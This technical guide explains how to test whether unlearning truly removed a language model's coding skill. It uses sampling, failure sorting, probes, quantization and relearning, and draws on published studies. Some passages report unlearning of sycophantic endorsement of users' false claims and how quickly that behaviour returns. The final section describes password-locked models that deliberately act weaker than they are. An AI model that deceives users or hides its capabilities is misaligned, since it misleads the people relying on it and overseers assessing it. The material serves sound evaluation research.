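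Separate runs at temperatures of 0.2, 0.8 and 1.0 cover a reasonable range. Low temperatures keep samples close to the model's most likely answer, while higher ones produce rarer answers more often. But random choices harm code more than short factual answers, because one wrong token can break a program. If a program needs 60 tokens and the model picks an acceptable one 99 percent of the time, all 60 are acceptable in 55 percent of attempts. At 97 percent per token, that falls to 16 percent.

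The evaluator should also set top-p to 1. Top-p limits each choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach p. At a top-p of 0.2, the most likely token is always chosen if its probability is above 20 percent, so decoding is nearly greedy whatever the temperature. On TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues found that raising the temperature to 1.0 barely increased leaks with top-p at 0.2, but raising top-p to 1.0 exposed leaks even at a temperature of 0.2.

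The original model needs as many samples as the unlearned model at each temperature, scored on the extended tests, because more attempts also produce more lucky passes on the base tests. If the original model also does badly at 1.0, the unlearned model's failures at that temperature are weak evidence of forgetting, and the runs at 0.2 and 0.8 should count for more.

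## Find out why the answers fail and whether the skill survives in other tasks

When pass@1 is zero, the failed answers are better evidence of what happened to the skill than the score is. An evaluator who saved the raw text of every answer can sort them without running the model again.

### Sort the failures

Each failed answer belongs in one of six classes. The examples here are for task 2, the shared-elements problem:

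| Class | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal or stock message | "I can't help with that" | Suppression, because the answer never put the skill to use |
| No code | Blank lines, or one word over and over | General damage, if answers on other subjects look the same |
| Code the extractor missed | A correct function in the middle of an explanation | A measurement fault |
| Code that does not parse | A missing bracket | Damage to the model's Python, or an answer that hit the length limit |
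| Code that crashes | A call to a function that doesn't exist | Partial damage, or sound logic with a slip |
| Code that runs and is wrong | A function that returns the whole first list | Lost problem-solving, or a push away from the right answer |

The evaluator should work down the list in this order, since a check for crashes makes sense only for code that parses.

Python's own parser can do much of the sorting, but it accepts some answers that contain no program. An empty answer is valid Python, and so is a page of blank lines or a lone comment. Unlearned models do produce such answers. Shan and colleagues ran DPO and another unlearning method, FLAT, as comparisons for UNBIND, and trained both towards the one-line comment "# Code removed by request." A parse check should therefore also look for a function:

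```
import ast

def has_function(code):
    try:
        tree = ast.parse(code)
    except (SyntaxError, ValueError):
        return False
    return any(isinstance(node, ast.FunctionDef)
               for node in ast.walk(tree))
```

Strict format rules can hide many correct answers. *LightMTP*, a comparison of training methods for small language models, gave its baseline model five attempts at each school mathematics problem in GSM8K. The model's output contained the right number for 42 percent of problems, but gave it in the required format for only 5 percent. Some of those numbers probably appeared by luck. A program is much less likely to be right by luck, so an evaluator testing code can safely run a second, looser extractor that tries every stretch of the answer that parses. If the two scores differ, both belong in the results.

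The length limit can cause a similar error. Shan and colleagues allow 128 new tokens per answer, which is enough for most MBPP solutions. But an unlearned model that opens with a long explanation could reach the limit halfway through a correct function, and the fragment would not parse. Rerunning those problems with a higher limit shows whether the limit caused the failures.

Many crashes come from small mistakes that are weak evidence of whether the model can program. Two examples in *LightMTP* are a function that uses `math.sqrt` without importing `math`, and one that names an input `divisor` and then refers to `dividor`. The evaluator can add the missing import or correct the name and run the tests again. If the program now passes, the model had the solution. The original model's answers need the same repairs, or the comparison will favour the unlearned model.

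Programs that run but return the wrong result take the most judgement to interpret, and a random sample of 50 is enough to start with. If the task is to find the elements that two lists share, a function that returns the elements found in either list shows that the model understood most of the task, while one that reverses a string does not. The original model's failures are the natural comparison, because some wrong programs would appear even without unlearning. Xie and colleagues' Llama model failed the base tests on 116 problems before any unlearning.

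### Count parsing and solving separately

*LightMTP* also contains a detailed breakdown of MBPP failures. None of its models had undergone unlearning. The baseline was a model of about 1.4 billion parameters, with Python making up about a tenth of its training data. It wrote ten answers to each of the 90 validation problems at a temperature of 0.7, and the figures are averages over three training runs. About 96 percent of the answers parsed as Python, and about 4 percent solved the problem. The failing answers divide as follows:

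| Result | Share of failing answers |
|---|---|
| Ran and gave a wrong answer | 58.8% |
| Used a value of the wrong type | 17.8% |
| Used an undefined name | 8.3% |
| Syntax or indentation error | 5.1% |
| Asked for a list position that doesn't exist | 4.3% |
| Other errors and timeouts | 5.7% |

This model had learned to write Python but could rarely solve a problem with it. Across the six versions of the model in the breakdown, the best solved about 60 percent more problems than the worst, even though the share of answers that parsed stayed between 95.3 and 96.4 percent.

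Suppose an unlearning method lowers a model's MBPP score from 69 percent to zero, but 96 percent of its answers still contain valid functions. The model has kept much of what it needs to program, so it would be wrong to say that its coding ability was removed. If only 5 percent of the answers parse, the model has lost more, and the evaluator needs to check whether its English has also become worse. The coding scores that Xie and colleagues report could come from either case.

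### When unlearning breaks the language itself

*Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, by Jiang, Dong and colleagues, shows that very low scores can have little to do with forgetting a skill. They tried to make CodeLlama-7B forget 100 code files while keeping its ability to program. The four existing methods they tried all suppressed the files well, with a forgetting score of about 90 percent, but performance on HumanEval fell by more than 60 percent.

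When Jiang and colleagues read the outputs, they found refusals, code with broken syntax, and answers that had collapsed into a single frequent token, such as a line break or a special marker from the model's training. They give examples of these failures but no counts, so the study doesn't show which was most common. They attribute the failures to code being unusually fragile, because it has strict syntax and each line depends on exact names from earlier ones. They conclude that unlearning code tends to also damage a model's basic knowledge of programming languages.

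Before testing whether an attacker could recover the forgotten files, they also excluded every model that had kept less than 60 percent of its coding performance, because a broken model can't reproduce the files and would appear to resist the attack. When coding is the ability being removed, the evaluator can't use coding performance to screen out broken models, but can set a similar threshold for fluent English, general knowledge and following simple instructions.

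Damage can also cross from one programming language to another. Shan and colleagues used FLAT to make a Qwen model forget 300 Java programs. FLAT cut overlap with those programs by 99 percent, but left the model with only 6 percent of its general usefulness, a combined measure that includes HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Both benchmarks are in Python, so unlearning the Java programs also badly damaged the model's Python ability.

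### Test the knowledge without asking for a program

A model that cannot produce a program may still contain considerable information about what a correct one looks like, and several tests can detect it.

One test compares the probabilities that the model gives to two finished programs. The evaluator takes a correct solution and makes a small change that breaks it. For task 2, the pair could be:

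```
return [x for x in a if x in b]        # correct
return [x for x in a if x not in b]    # wrong
```

The log-probability of a program is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, given the prompt and the tokens before them. The model gets the pair right if

log P(correct program | prompt) > log P(wrong program | prompt)

The test works even if the model would never write either program by itself. Suppose an unlearned model starts almost every answer with an apology. If the evaluator supplies the function up to the last condition, the model may still give `in` a probability of 6 percent and `not` 2 percent, which is the right order even though both are low. A method that makes all programs of this kind less likely should lower both probabilities in a pair by about the same factor, so their order can stay the same.

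Random guessing gets half the pairs right on average, so with one pair for each of the 378 problems, a score above about 55 percent is unlikely to be luck. But the correct program may also be the more common piece of Python, and a model could score well by choosing the more common code. To control for this, test each pair again with a second description that makes the other program correct. For example, if the prompt asks for the elements of the first list that are missing from the second, `not in` becomes correct. A model that can match programs to descriptions should then switch to the other program.

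*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar et al., 2026) lists 20 kinds of edit that can produce such wrong programs automatically. The edits include replacing `+` with `-`, replacing `==` with `!=`, changing a constant from 5 to 6 and deleting a statement. Some edits leave a program's behaviour unchanged, so the evaluator must run the tests to confirm that each edited program fails.

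The original model has to be tested first, because even capable models can do badly on this test. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) cites earlier evidence that token probabilities barely separate passing programs from failing ones. If the original model gets only 58 percent of the pairs right, a fall to 52 percent after unlearning means very little.

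The evaluator can also test whether the model recognises a correct program. Campos and colleagues show a model a problem and a program and ask whether the program is correct, allowing only "Yes" or "No". Asking the model to choose among four programs makes a lucky guess less likely. The evaluator needs to shuffle their order, since some models tend to pick the first option.

A wrong choice is weak evidence that the model has forgotten how to program. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026) examined cases in which a model misjudged whether two programs in different languages do the same thing. In some, the model recognised the algorithm but did not check what the code did. In another 17 cases, the model was right and the benchmark's label was wrong, and 13 of those labels were wrong because the problem had more than one valid solution.

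An evaluator can test a model that has stopped writing code by asking it to predict a program's output, because the answer doesn't need to contain code. For example, the prompt could contain a function that finds the elements two lists share, along with the lists 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10. The right answer is 4 and 5. MBPP+ already has thousands of inputs with known outputs. The evaluator should leave out the description and rename the function `f`, so that the model has to read the code instead of guessing from the function's purpose. Outputs that can only be true or false are too easy to guess.

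If an unlearned model does as well as the original on these tests, it has kept much of its knowledge of programming. It may still have lost the ability to write programs, because reading and writing code are different skills.

### What probes can and cannot show

A probe tests for knowledge inside the model. The evaluator records the model's activations while it processes correct and incorrect programs, then trains a simple classifier to tell the two apart from the activations alone. If the classifier works on new programs, the activations contain information about correctness.

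Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, used probes to check whether forgetting had gone deep. They trained Llama-2-7B to do a task with two possible answers, then trained it on up to 1,000 examples of the same task with randomly chosen answers. They did this for 21 tasks, including science questions, reading comprehension and judging whether one statement follows from another. None involved programming. They measured how far accuracy fell towards the 50 percent expected from guessing:

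forget ratio = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 1/2)

The formula also suits the tests with pairs of programs, where the retention ratio would be misleading. A model that falls from 90 to 54 percent accuracy is now close to guessing, and its forget ratio is 0.9, but its retention ratio is still 60 percent. For tests with four options, the chance level in the formula is 1/4 instead of 1/2.

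After the forgetting stage, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas trained linear probes to separate right answers from wrong ones. The probes worked about as well as before, even on tasks where the model's own answers had become random. The researchers conclude that this kind of forgetting is shallow.

*From Brewing to Resolution* (2026), a study of how models reason about code, points out that when a probe can decode information from a model's activations, this does not show that the model's remaining layers can decode it too. An unlearning method might leave the activations in the middle of the network intact but destroy whatever turned them into programs. A probe would still succeed, but the model would have to relearn part of the skill.

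The probe may also have learned the task itself from its training examples. A common check is to train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If that probe does nearly as well, the original probe's success is weak evidence about the model.

A probe for code correctness can succeed by recognising hard problems. Campos and colleagues tested several predictors of whether a program is correct, including probes, on two current models. The predictors carried over fairly well between benchmarks, but largely because they identified problems on which the model tends to fail. They were much worse at ranking different programs for the same problem. Prompt length can also help a probe. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) used the model's activations on the prompt to predict whether its first attempt would pass. Prompt length alone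 predicted this better than guessing, although a signal remained after he controlled for it.

*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) controls for problem difficulty by comparing a model's passing and failing attempts at the same problem. An unlearned model that scores zero has no passing attempts, so this comparison isn't possible with its own programs. The evaluator can instead collect passing and failing programs from the original model and give them to both models as input.

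A probe that finds nothing is weak evidence that the ability was removed, because the probe may have used the wrong prompt or read the wrong activations. Ribeiro and colleagues tried 576 combinations of model, data, prompt and method for finding a direction in the activations that separates correct programs from incorrect ones. No single combination was best, and the best prompt and the best place to read the activations changed from one benchmark to the other.

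A more demanding experiment changes the model's activations and measures the effect on its output. Campos and colleagues run a model on two programs and copy part of its internal state from the first run into the second. If the verdict on the second program changes from "No" to "Yes" to match the first, the later layers respond to the copied information. The copied state may act through a route that the model doesn't normally use, but this is still better evidence of usable knowledge than a probe provides, especially if copying random parts of the state has no such effect.

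### Try other coding tasks

How much forgetting carries over to new questions can depend on the task. After Zhang, Choshen and Andreas trained their model on random answers, it still scored 86 percent on new questions from ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, and 69 percent on PIQA, which tests physical common sense. On RTE and QNLI, which involve relations between two texts, it scored 50 percent, the same as guessing. That exact match partly reflects their rule of stopping training once test accuracy fell below 50 percent. But accuracy on ARC Easy never got near 50 percent, even though training could continue for 100 passes through the data.

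How much the model forgot depended more on the task the researchers tested than on the task they had tried to remove. After training on random answers to science questions, the model still did well on other science questions but guessed when judging whether one text follows from another. The pattern was similar with two other models and when the researchers trained on consistently wrong answers instead of random ones. Broad tasks, on which the model's activations varied more, were somewhat harder to forget. If that holds for code, an unlearning method could suppress short MBPP exercises much more thoroughly than programming as a whole.

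Results from Shan and colleagues show such a split between two sets of Python problems. Several of the methods they compared with UNBIND damaged the coding skill of their Qwen model:

| Method | HumanEval+ solved, before and after | MBPP+ solved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GSS | 91 → 58 (64% kept) | 233 → 15 (6% kept) |
| Conformal Unlearning | 78 → 69 (88% kept) | 225 → 53 (24% kept) |
| FLAT | 78 → 43 (55% kept) | 225 → 200 (89% kept) |

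With GSS applied, the model still solved 58 of the 164 HumanEval+ problems, although its MBPP+ score alone would suggest that it had almost lost the ability to write Python. GSS shifts the model's internal activity while it runs, and Conformal Unlearning adds instructions to the prompt and checks the answers, so neither changes the weights.

The format of the problems may explain the split. HumanEval+ gives the model the start of a function and a comment that describes it, while MBPP+ describes the task in a sentence. Shan and colleagues also clean up the answers to the two sets differently, so some of the MBPP+ failures may be errors in extracting the answer. Sorting the failed answers would show which explanation is right.

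Xie and colleagues and Li, Sun and Weng tested coding only on MBPP and MBPP+, so their methods may mainly affect problems in that format. A wider evaluation could start close to MBPP and move away from it:

| Test | Version of the shared-elements task |
|---|---|
| Reworded request | "Two friends each wrote down some numbers. I need a script that finds the ones they both chose." |
| Worked examples | The usual description, after three solved problems on other subjects |
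| Supplied opening | The usual description, with `def similar_elements(a, b):` already in the answer |
| HumanEval+ format | The start of a function and a comment to complete |
| New problem | Find the elements that occur an odd number of times in both lists |
| Another language | The usual description, with a request for Java or JavaScript |
| Debugging | A function that returns the wrong elements, with a test that it fails |

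The reworded request is the most important test for a method that filters queries, such as Key Space Detection. A filter fitted to MBPP learns what MBPP queries have in common. They are about programming, but they are also short, and many begin with "Write a function to". The question about the two friends has little in common with them except the subject, so the filter may miss it. To measure this, the evaluator can reword the problems that the original model solves and count how many get past the filter.

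Shan and colleagues tested UNBIND under changed prompts. They put the start of a target program inside a new instruction or a marked code block, or extended it with the next 16, 32 or 64 tokens. They then measured the longest passage of each program that the Qwen model could still reproduce, as a share of the withheld text. The average fell from 80 percent before unlearning to 6 percent with UNBIND. But every prompt still contained the original opening code. A user who wants a new program can describe it in any words, so testing whether a skill is gone requires more varied prompts.

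Worked examples and a supplied opening help a model that can still program but no longer starts an answer properly. If the unlearned model writes a correct function when given `def similar_elements(a, b):`, the method has mainly suppressed the first few tokens. The worked examples should not contain the algorithm that the new problem needs, because the model could copy it. They may also raise the original model's score, so the evaluator should compare the gains of the original and unlearned models.

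Problems written after a model's training ended reduce the chance that it succeeds by recalling a published solution. They are most useful when an unlearned model still solves some of MBPP+. If it also solves the new problems, it has kept more than memorised answers.

To test other programming languages, the evaluator needs equivalent tests and the original model's score in each one. A model that fails in Python but solves the same problems in JavaScript has kept the algorithms and lost only the ability to write them in Python. Shan and colleagues also used UNBIND on Java and JavaScript programs, where it cut overlap by at least 97 percent, but they built a new detector for each language. Their experiment shows that the method works in three languages, but it doesn't show whether unlearning in one affects the others.

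Debugging can reveal an ability that doesn't show when the model writes from scratch, because the model has to change only a line or two. The evaluator can create the broken programs using the small edits that Ribeiro and colleagues list. A program returned unchanged always fails the test, and the evaluator should count such answers separately because a model that copies its input has not attempted a repair.

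## Change the weights and test again: quantization and further training

The tests so far leave the model's weights unchanged. An evaluator with a copy of the weights can also change them slightly and run MBPP again. If the change carries no information about programming and the score still rises, the ability must already have been in the model. Quantization, which rounds the weights, takes the least compute of these changes, and further training reveals the most.

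### Rounding the weights

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model needs less memory. It requires no training data and usually takes minutes. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) showed that quantization alone can bring back knowledge that a model had apparently unlearned.

*QUAIL* (2026) explains why. With N bits per weight, simple quantization allows only evenly spaced values between the smallest and largest weight, w_min and w_max. The gap between neighbouring values is

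Δ = (w_max − w_min) / 2^N

Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest allowed value. If unlearning changed a weight by much less than Δ, the spacing between allowed values, the old and new weights will usually round to the same value.

Suppose the weights in a layer run from −0.4 to 0.4, and unlearning lowers one of them from 0.112 to 0.110:

| Precision | Gap Δ | Original weight after rounding | Unlearned weight after rounding |
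|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 0.0031 | 0.1125 | 0.1094 |
| 4 bits | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Rounding to 4 bits erases the edit. If weights were spread evenly between the allowed values, rounding would erase a change of 0.002 in 96 percent of cases at 4 bits and 36 percent at 8 bits. When rounding erases most of the edits, the rounded unlearned model is almost the same as the rounded original.

Larger weight changes should survive quantization better. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* reports promising results from unlearning with a higher learning rate, which makes each training step bigger, but a high rate can also damage the model. *KUDA* (2026), a newer unlearning method, did fairly well when tested on news articles, books and questions about hazardous knowledge. The models were unlearned at 16 bits and then rounded to 8 and 4. Some individual scores changed at 4 bits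 and the models became somewhat less useful, but the forgotten material did not consistently return.

Xie and colleagues report no quantization test for Reveal and Release. Its first subtraction, with a weight of 4, will probably survive rounding better than most edits. The last subtraction, which took the Llama model from 40 solved MBPP problems to one, has a weight of only 0.4, so 4-bit quantization might undo part of its effect.

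Before rounding, the evaluator has to merge the LoRA modules into the main weights, because many tools can round the main weights and keep the modules at full precision, which would leave the unlearning edit untouched. The original model needs the same rounding, since lower precision can reduce its coding ability too. If the unlearned model goes from zero to 30 solved problems after rounding, the ability was only suppressed, because rounding can't add the ability to write Python. If it stays at zero, the evaluator learns only that the edit is large enough to survive rounding. The test adds little for Key Space Detection and Neuron Adjust, which leave the weights unchanged.

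### What happened between the steps of Reveal and Release

Xie and colleagues did not set out to restore coding, but their procedure includes a round of further training on the damaged model, and they published the scores after every step. The number of solved problems out of 378 is in brackets:

| Step | MBPP | MBPP+ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama model | 0.659 (249) | 0.553 (209) | 0.744 |
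| Subtract the coding module, weight 4 | 0.053 (20) | 0.045 (17) | 0.596 |
| Add a module trained on GSM8K, weight 1 | 0.106 (40) | 0.085 (32) | 0.682 |
| Subtract a new coding module, weight 0.4 | 0.003 (1) | 0.000 (0) | 0.651 |

The mathematics module doubled the number of solved MBPP problems from 20 to 40, which is unlikely to be chance. Even if the model had lost all 20 earlier problems and gained 40 others, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 1 percent of the time. A difference in prompts or software could also change the count, and may explain why the two baselines differ (249 and 262), but here it would have had to double the count.

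GSM8K's solutions are short calculations explained in English, so they can't have taught the model Python. The model must therefore still have known enough Python after the first subtraction to solve more than the 20 problems it did. It is unclear what had prevented it from solving the others.

The subtraction may have pushed the model away from writing programs, and the mathematics module may have pushed it partway back. Xie and colleagues chose GSM8K as retain data because Li, Sun and Weng had found that coding and mathematics activate overlapping neurons. Training those neurons on mathematics could partly reverse an edit aimed at code.

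The other possibility is that subtracting a module at four times its trained strength damaged the model more generally, making it worse at following instructions or finishing an answer. Its GSM8K score fell from 0.744 to 0.596 at the same step, then rose to 0.682 with the mathematics module. Repairing that damage would help the model pass more tests of every kind, including some in Python.

The sizes of the two recoveries don't show whether the subtraction mainly caused general damage. The GSM8K score regained 58 percent of what it had lost, and the MBPP score regained 9 percent. If the damage were mainly general, one would expect coding to recover more. But the module's training data came from GSM8K, so the GSM8K score exaggerates how much of the model the module repaired.

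The same rebound appears in the other two tasks in the paper. In the names task, Xie and colleagues ran three rounds of adding and subtracting. The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed names and false ones:

| Round | After subtracting the names module | After training on the other categories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.247 | 0.478 |
| 2 | 0.179 | 0.318 |
| 3 | 0.031 | 0.321 |

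The original score for spotting people was 0.537. By the third round the ability looked almost gone, but training on organisations, places, dates and concepts brought back 60 percent of the original score. This rebound is larger than the one in coding, although some of the skill may have carried over because spotting organisations is close to spotting people. A final small subtraction then lowered the score to 0.143. In the toxicity task, the retain module raised the share of toxic answers to difficult prompts from 4.8 to 12.5 percent. Perplexity on ordinary text also improved, which is consistent with general repair.

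In all three tasks, the published result is measured right after a subtraction, which lowers the score on the forgotten ability. Anyone who downloads the model and trains it for an ordinary purpose adds the next step in the sequence.

To separate the two explanations for coding, the evaluator can train a module on ordinary English instructions with no code or mathematics, then add it to the model that solved 20 problems, at a weight that returns perplexity and general knowledge to their original levels. If the subtraction had caused general damage, the MBPP score should rise to about 40 or higher. If it stays near 20, the obstacle is specific to code, and the mathematics module was weakening that obstacle. The evaluator should then repeat the experiment on the finished model, where a clear rise would show that some coding ability survived the last subtraction as well.

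### Forgotten facts and behaviours often come back

In a relearning test, the evaluator deliberately trains the unlearned model for a short time and measures how much of the removed knowledge or ability returns. The main recent studies removed facts and behaviours rather than coding ability, so their results show how unlearning methods tend to fail, but their numbers can't be applied to MBPP.

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, ran one fixed test on 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The aim of unlearning was to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, which they measured with four-option questions, so guessing scores about 25 percent. They trained each model on 50 documents from the forget set, going through them five times at a learning rate of 0.00001. That is a little over 60 steps. Three of the methods had forgotten almost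 nothing to begin with. These are the other eight:

| Method | Biology, before relearning | Biology, after | General knowledge, before relearning | General knowledge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-RMU | 26.9% | 68.7% | 61.4% | 64.6% |
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 64.7% | 64.6% |
| SimNPO | 50.2% | 69.7% | 60.8% | 65.1% |
| NPO | 52.9% | 69.4% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| DPO | 64.1% | 69.8% | 64.1% | 65.7% |
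| GD (GradDiff) | 24.7% | 27.2% | 24.0% | 25.7% |
| GA | 24.7% | 24.7% | 26.8% | 28.7% |
| LoKU+FILA | 23.4% | 24.8% | 25.3% | 25.9% |

Before any unlearning, the model scored 69.8 percent on biology and 65.7 percent on general knowledge. Of the five unlearned models that still worked, Adaptive-RMU looked best. It had lost the most on biology, so it also had the most to regain, and it regained nearly 42 points in the relearning test. All five models recovered at least 97 percent of what they had lost and finished within about a point of the original score.

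The training documents may have contained some of the answers, but that can't explain much of the result, because the RMU model answered about 460 more of the 1,273 biology questions correctly after training, and 50 documents are unlikely to cover so many. A general recovery in ability doesn't explain it either, because the model's general knowledge score had barely fallen during unlearning and did not rise with further training.

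The last three methods in the table had reduced the model to guessing on every subject, and Ataee and Triantafillou attribute the lack of recovery after relearning to this collapse. They also used only one learning rate, at the low end of the usual range, and stronger training might have revived these models. On another model, Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent (GA) had cut general knowledge from 60.4 to 26.3 percent. The same relearning raised scores on the forgotten subjects by an average of 16.5 points. This rise may reflect a general repair, because a broken model that starts answering multiple-choice questions properly again will gain points in every subject. Interpreting the score on the forgotten subjects therefore also requires the general score after relearning.

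Behaviours can return even faster than facts. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, tried to stop two reasoning models from endorsing a user's false claim when their instructions told them to please the user. The models knew the right answer and gave it when asked neutrally. Unlearning nearly ended the behaviour on new questions, and ten training steps on ten examples brought it back:

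| Share of new questions on which the model endorsed the false claim | QwQ-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.1% | 63.1% |
| After unlearning | 2.9% | 6.8% |
| After ten steps on examples outside the forget set | 71.8% | 77.7% |

Ten examples might be enough to teach the behaviour, so its fast return does not prove that it had survived. Tang and Khanna checked this by training the original models in the same way and looking only at questions on which those models had stayed honest. The models then gave in on 44 and 31 percent of those questions. Restoring the behaviour was therefore easier than creating it, but the comparison is imperfect because the original models already showed the behaviour on other questions.

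Ordinary training did much less damage to the unlearning here. The tested versions stayed at 2 to 6 percent after 100 steps on honest answers to related questions. In the names task in Reveal and Release, by contrast, training on neighbouring categories undid much of the forgetting.

These recoveries agree with evidence from probes. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (Rupa and Andy, 2026) found that memorised text stayed readable inside models after five unlearning methods had changed the models' output.

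### Some newer methods hold up better

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) argue in *RepSelect* that most unlearning is easy to undo because it edits the same parts of the model that later training restores. They took the 50 directions in which a model's internal activity varies most on forget data. These directions carried general content, such as common words and broad subject terms. When they simulated an attacker with 50 training steps, about 34 percent of the weight change they analysed fell in those directions, as did 33 to 41 percent of the change from existing unlearning methods.

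Their method, RepSelect, weakens the dominant directions before each update. For an activation vector a, dominant directions v₁ to v_k and their strengths λ₁ to λ_k, it uses

a′ = a − Σ (1 − λ_min/λᵢ)(a · vᵢ) vᵢ

Only a tenth of the component remains for a direction ten times as strong as the weakest one in the set. The update then mostly affects directions specific to the forget data, and the share in the top 50 falls to about 6 percent.

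Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect on three models and five targets, which included hazardous knowledge, facts about real people, and flattery. They stopped each method once it had changed the model's predictions on ordinary text by a set amount, so that no method could score well by damaging the model overall. They then retrained each model for ten passes through separate examples and kept the highest score. In all 15 combinations of model and target, the reduction that remained after retraining was 4 to 40 times as large with RepSelect as with the best existing method. On hazardous biology with Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the forgotten answers rose only from 0.017 to 0.033. An attacker who knew how RepSelect worked did worse than one who simply trained the model.

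Those multiples are large partly because little of the older methods' forgetting survived. When models had to forget how to encourage animal abuse, RepSelect's remaining reduction was about 13 percent per token, which adds up over a long answer but is much smaller than the result on biology. RepSelect also leaves alone whatever the forget data share with other text, so it may have less to remove for coding if programming relies heavily on abilities that mathematics and English also use.

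A model can also resist relearning because it has become bad at learning anything. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, designed update-matched unlearning to avoid this. They let a copy of the unlearned model relearn the forgotten answers and record how its weights change. They then apply that change to the model they are defending and to an undefended copy. They train the defended model so that, after the change, it still fails on the forgotten answers but otherwise matches the undefended copy. It therefore learns to block one kind of change without resisting all change.

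To test it, they retrained models on 10 percent of the forgotten questions and measured how much of the correct answers to the rest came back. In a separate run, they trained the models to sort news stories by subject, which none of them had unlearned. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B on TOFU, the set of invented authors:

| Method | Forgotten answers, after unlearning | Forgotten answers, after retraining | News accuracy after training |
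|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 19.3 | 45.4 | 82.0% |
| GradDiff + update matching | 18.5 | 25.0 | 85.2% |
| RMU | 14.0 | 88.0 | 79.7% |
| RMU + update matching | 13.7 | 52.3 | 84.0% |
| NPO | 18.3 | 18.2 | 83.5% |

Across two sets of facts and two models, update matching lowered recovery by an average of 28.8 points for GradDiff, RMU and a third method, KLUE, but RMU still showed substantial recovery. The news column matters as much as the others, because the forgotten answers alone would have made two versions of the GradDiff defence look equally good. When Li, Tao and colleagues trained one version to match the copy as it was before the change, recovery was just as low, at 23.9, but news accuracy fell to 78.9 percent.

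Models unlearned with NPO recovered little of what was removed here, even without a defence, but they recovered almost everything in Ataee and Triantafillou's test. The kind of knowledge may explain the difference. Researchers inserted the facts about invented authors shortly before removing them, whereas a model learns biology throughout its original training. Sondej and colleagues avoided inserted facts because tests on them may make unlearning look more durable than it is. Coding ability also comes from the original training, so the biology results are probably the better guide for coding.

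### Why the usual control fails for a skill

Deeb and Roger (2024) examined whether unlearning removes information from the weights by training a model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others. This works because facts are largely independent, so knowing where one author was born does not help anyone guess the birthplace of another. If a model relearns the first fact and the second returns with it, the second must still have been in the weights.

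Programming exercises are not independent in this way. Training on a function that finds the largest number in a list teaches the model how to define a function, loop over a list and return a result, skills that help with the next exercise. A model that trains on 300 exercises and then solves 50 new ones may have recovered an old ability or learned a new one. Keeping the test problems separate still stops the model from passing by memory, but it no longer shows where the ability came from.

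The evaluator can partly avoid this problem by limiting what the training could teach. If training on ten short programs restores half of the original MBPP score, the model had almost certainly kept most of the skill, because ten programs are very unlikely to teach Python. Training data without any code work even better, as Reveal and Release showed with its mathematics module. If recovery is slower, the evaluator needs to compare the model with one that never learned to code.

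### Running a relearning test on MBPP

**Training data.** The evaluator needs sets of 10, 30, 100 and 300 Python exercises with solutions, each containing the smaller sets. It makes sense to build these sets twice, once from MBPP's training problems and once from another collection. The forget data probably came from the MBPP training problems, so training on them may just reverse the subtraction. Training on the other collection tests whether someone without the forget data could also restore the skill. In Tang and Khanna's experiment, examples from unseen questions restored slightly more of the behaviour on QwQ-32B than the forget set did. A final run should use English instructions with no code.

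The main score should come from held-out problems, meaning the MBPP+ problems that belong to MBPP's test split. There are at least 208 of these. The evaluator should find and remove any near copies of them in the training exercises.

Every model gets the same training budget, with the same examples and number of steps, fixed in advance. Published tests range from ten steps to several passes through a few hundred examples. With the smallest set, 50 steps would already show the model each program several times. The evaluator should also report whether the training changed all the weights or only a LoRA module.

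If the learning rate is too low, further training changes nothing, and if it is too high, training breaks the model. In both cases the ability doesn't return, so the unlearning looks successful. Tang and Khanna also tested counterfactual distillation, a simpler method that trains a model to give the same answers under pressure as it gives without it. They hardened this method by rehearsing the attack during unlearning, and after ten steps the hardened QwQ-32B endorsed false claims on 4.0 percent of questions. When they tripled the attacker's learning rate, that rose to 72.9 percent. It would be reasonable to try five rates between 0.000005 and 0.0003. The best rate may differ between models, so each model needs its own search, scored on MBPP's 90 validation problems.

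**The curve.** The evaluator measures pass@1 before training and after each set of examples, then plots the score against the number of examples. A second plot, for one set, can show the score after 5, 10, 25 and 50 steps. Two imaginary models that both start at zero, made from an original that scored 55 percent, might give these results:

| Training examples | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
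| 10 | 38% | 0% |
| 30 | 47% | 2% |
| 100 | 51% | 6% |
| 300 | 53% | 13% |

Model A recovers more than half of its original score within ten training examples, so unlearning had only suppressed the skill. Model B doesn't recover half of its score with 300. Its slow improvement could mean that it is learning to program again from very little, or that the unlearning left it too damaged to learn well.

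Two more measurements help tell these apart. GSM8K scores and perplexity at each point show whether the training is repairing the whole model. A separate run on an unrelated task, such as sorting news stories, shows whether the model can still learn at a normal rate. The original model should go through the same training, because exercises in MBPP's style may raise its score too.

### Check the test on a model with a hidden skill

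A flat curve is informative only if the test would have found a hidden ability. The evaluator can check this by running the test on a model known to have one. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) made such models by training them to do a task well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Without the password the model looks incompetent, but anyone with the password can confirm that it has the skill. They found that training on a small number of good examples was often enough to make the model perform well without the password.

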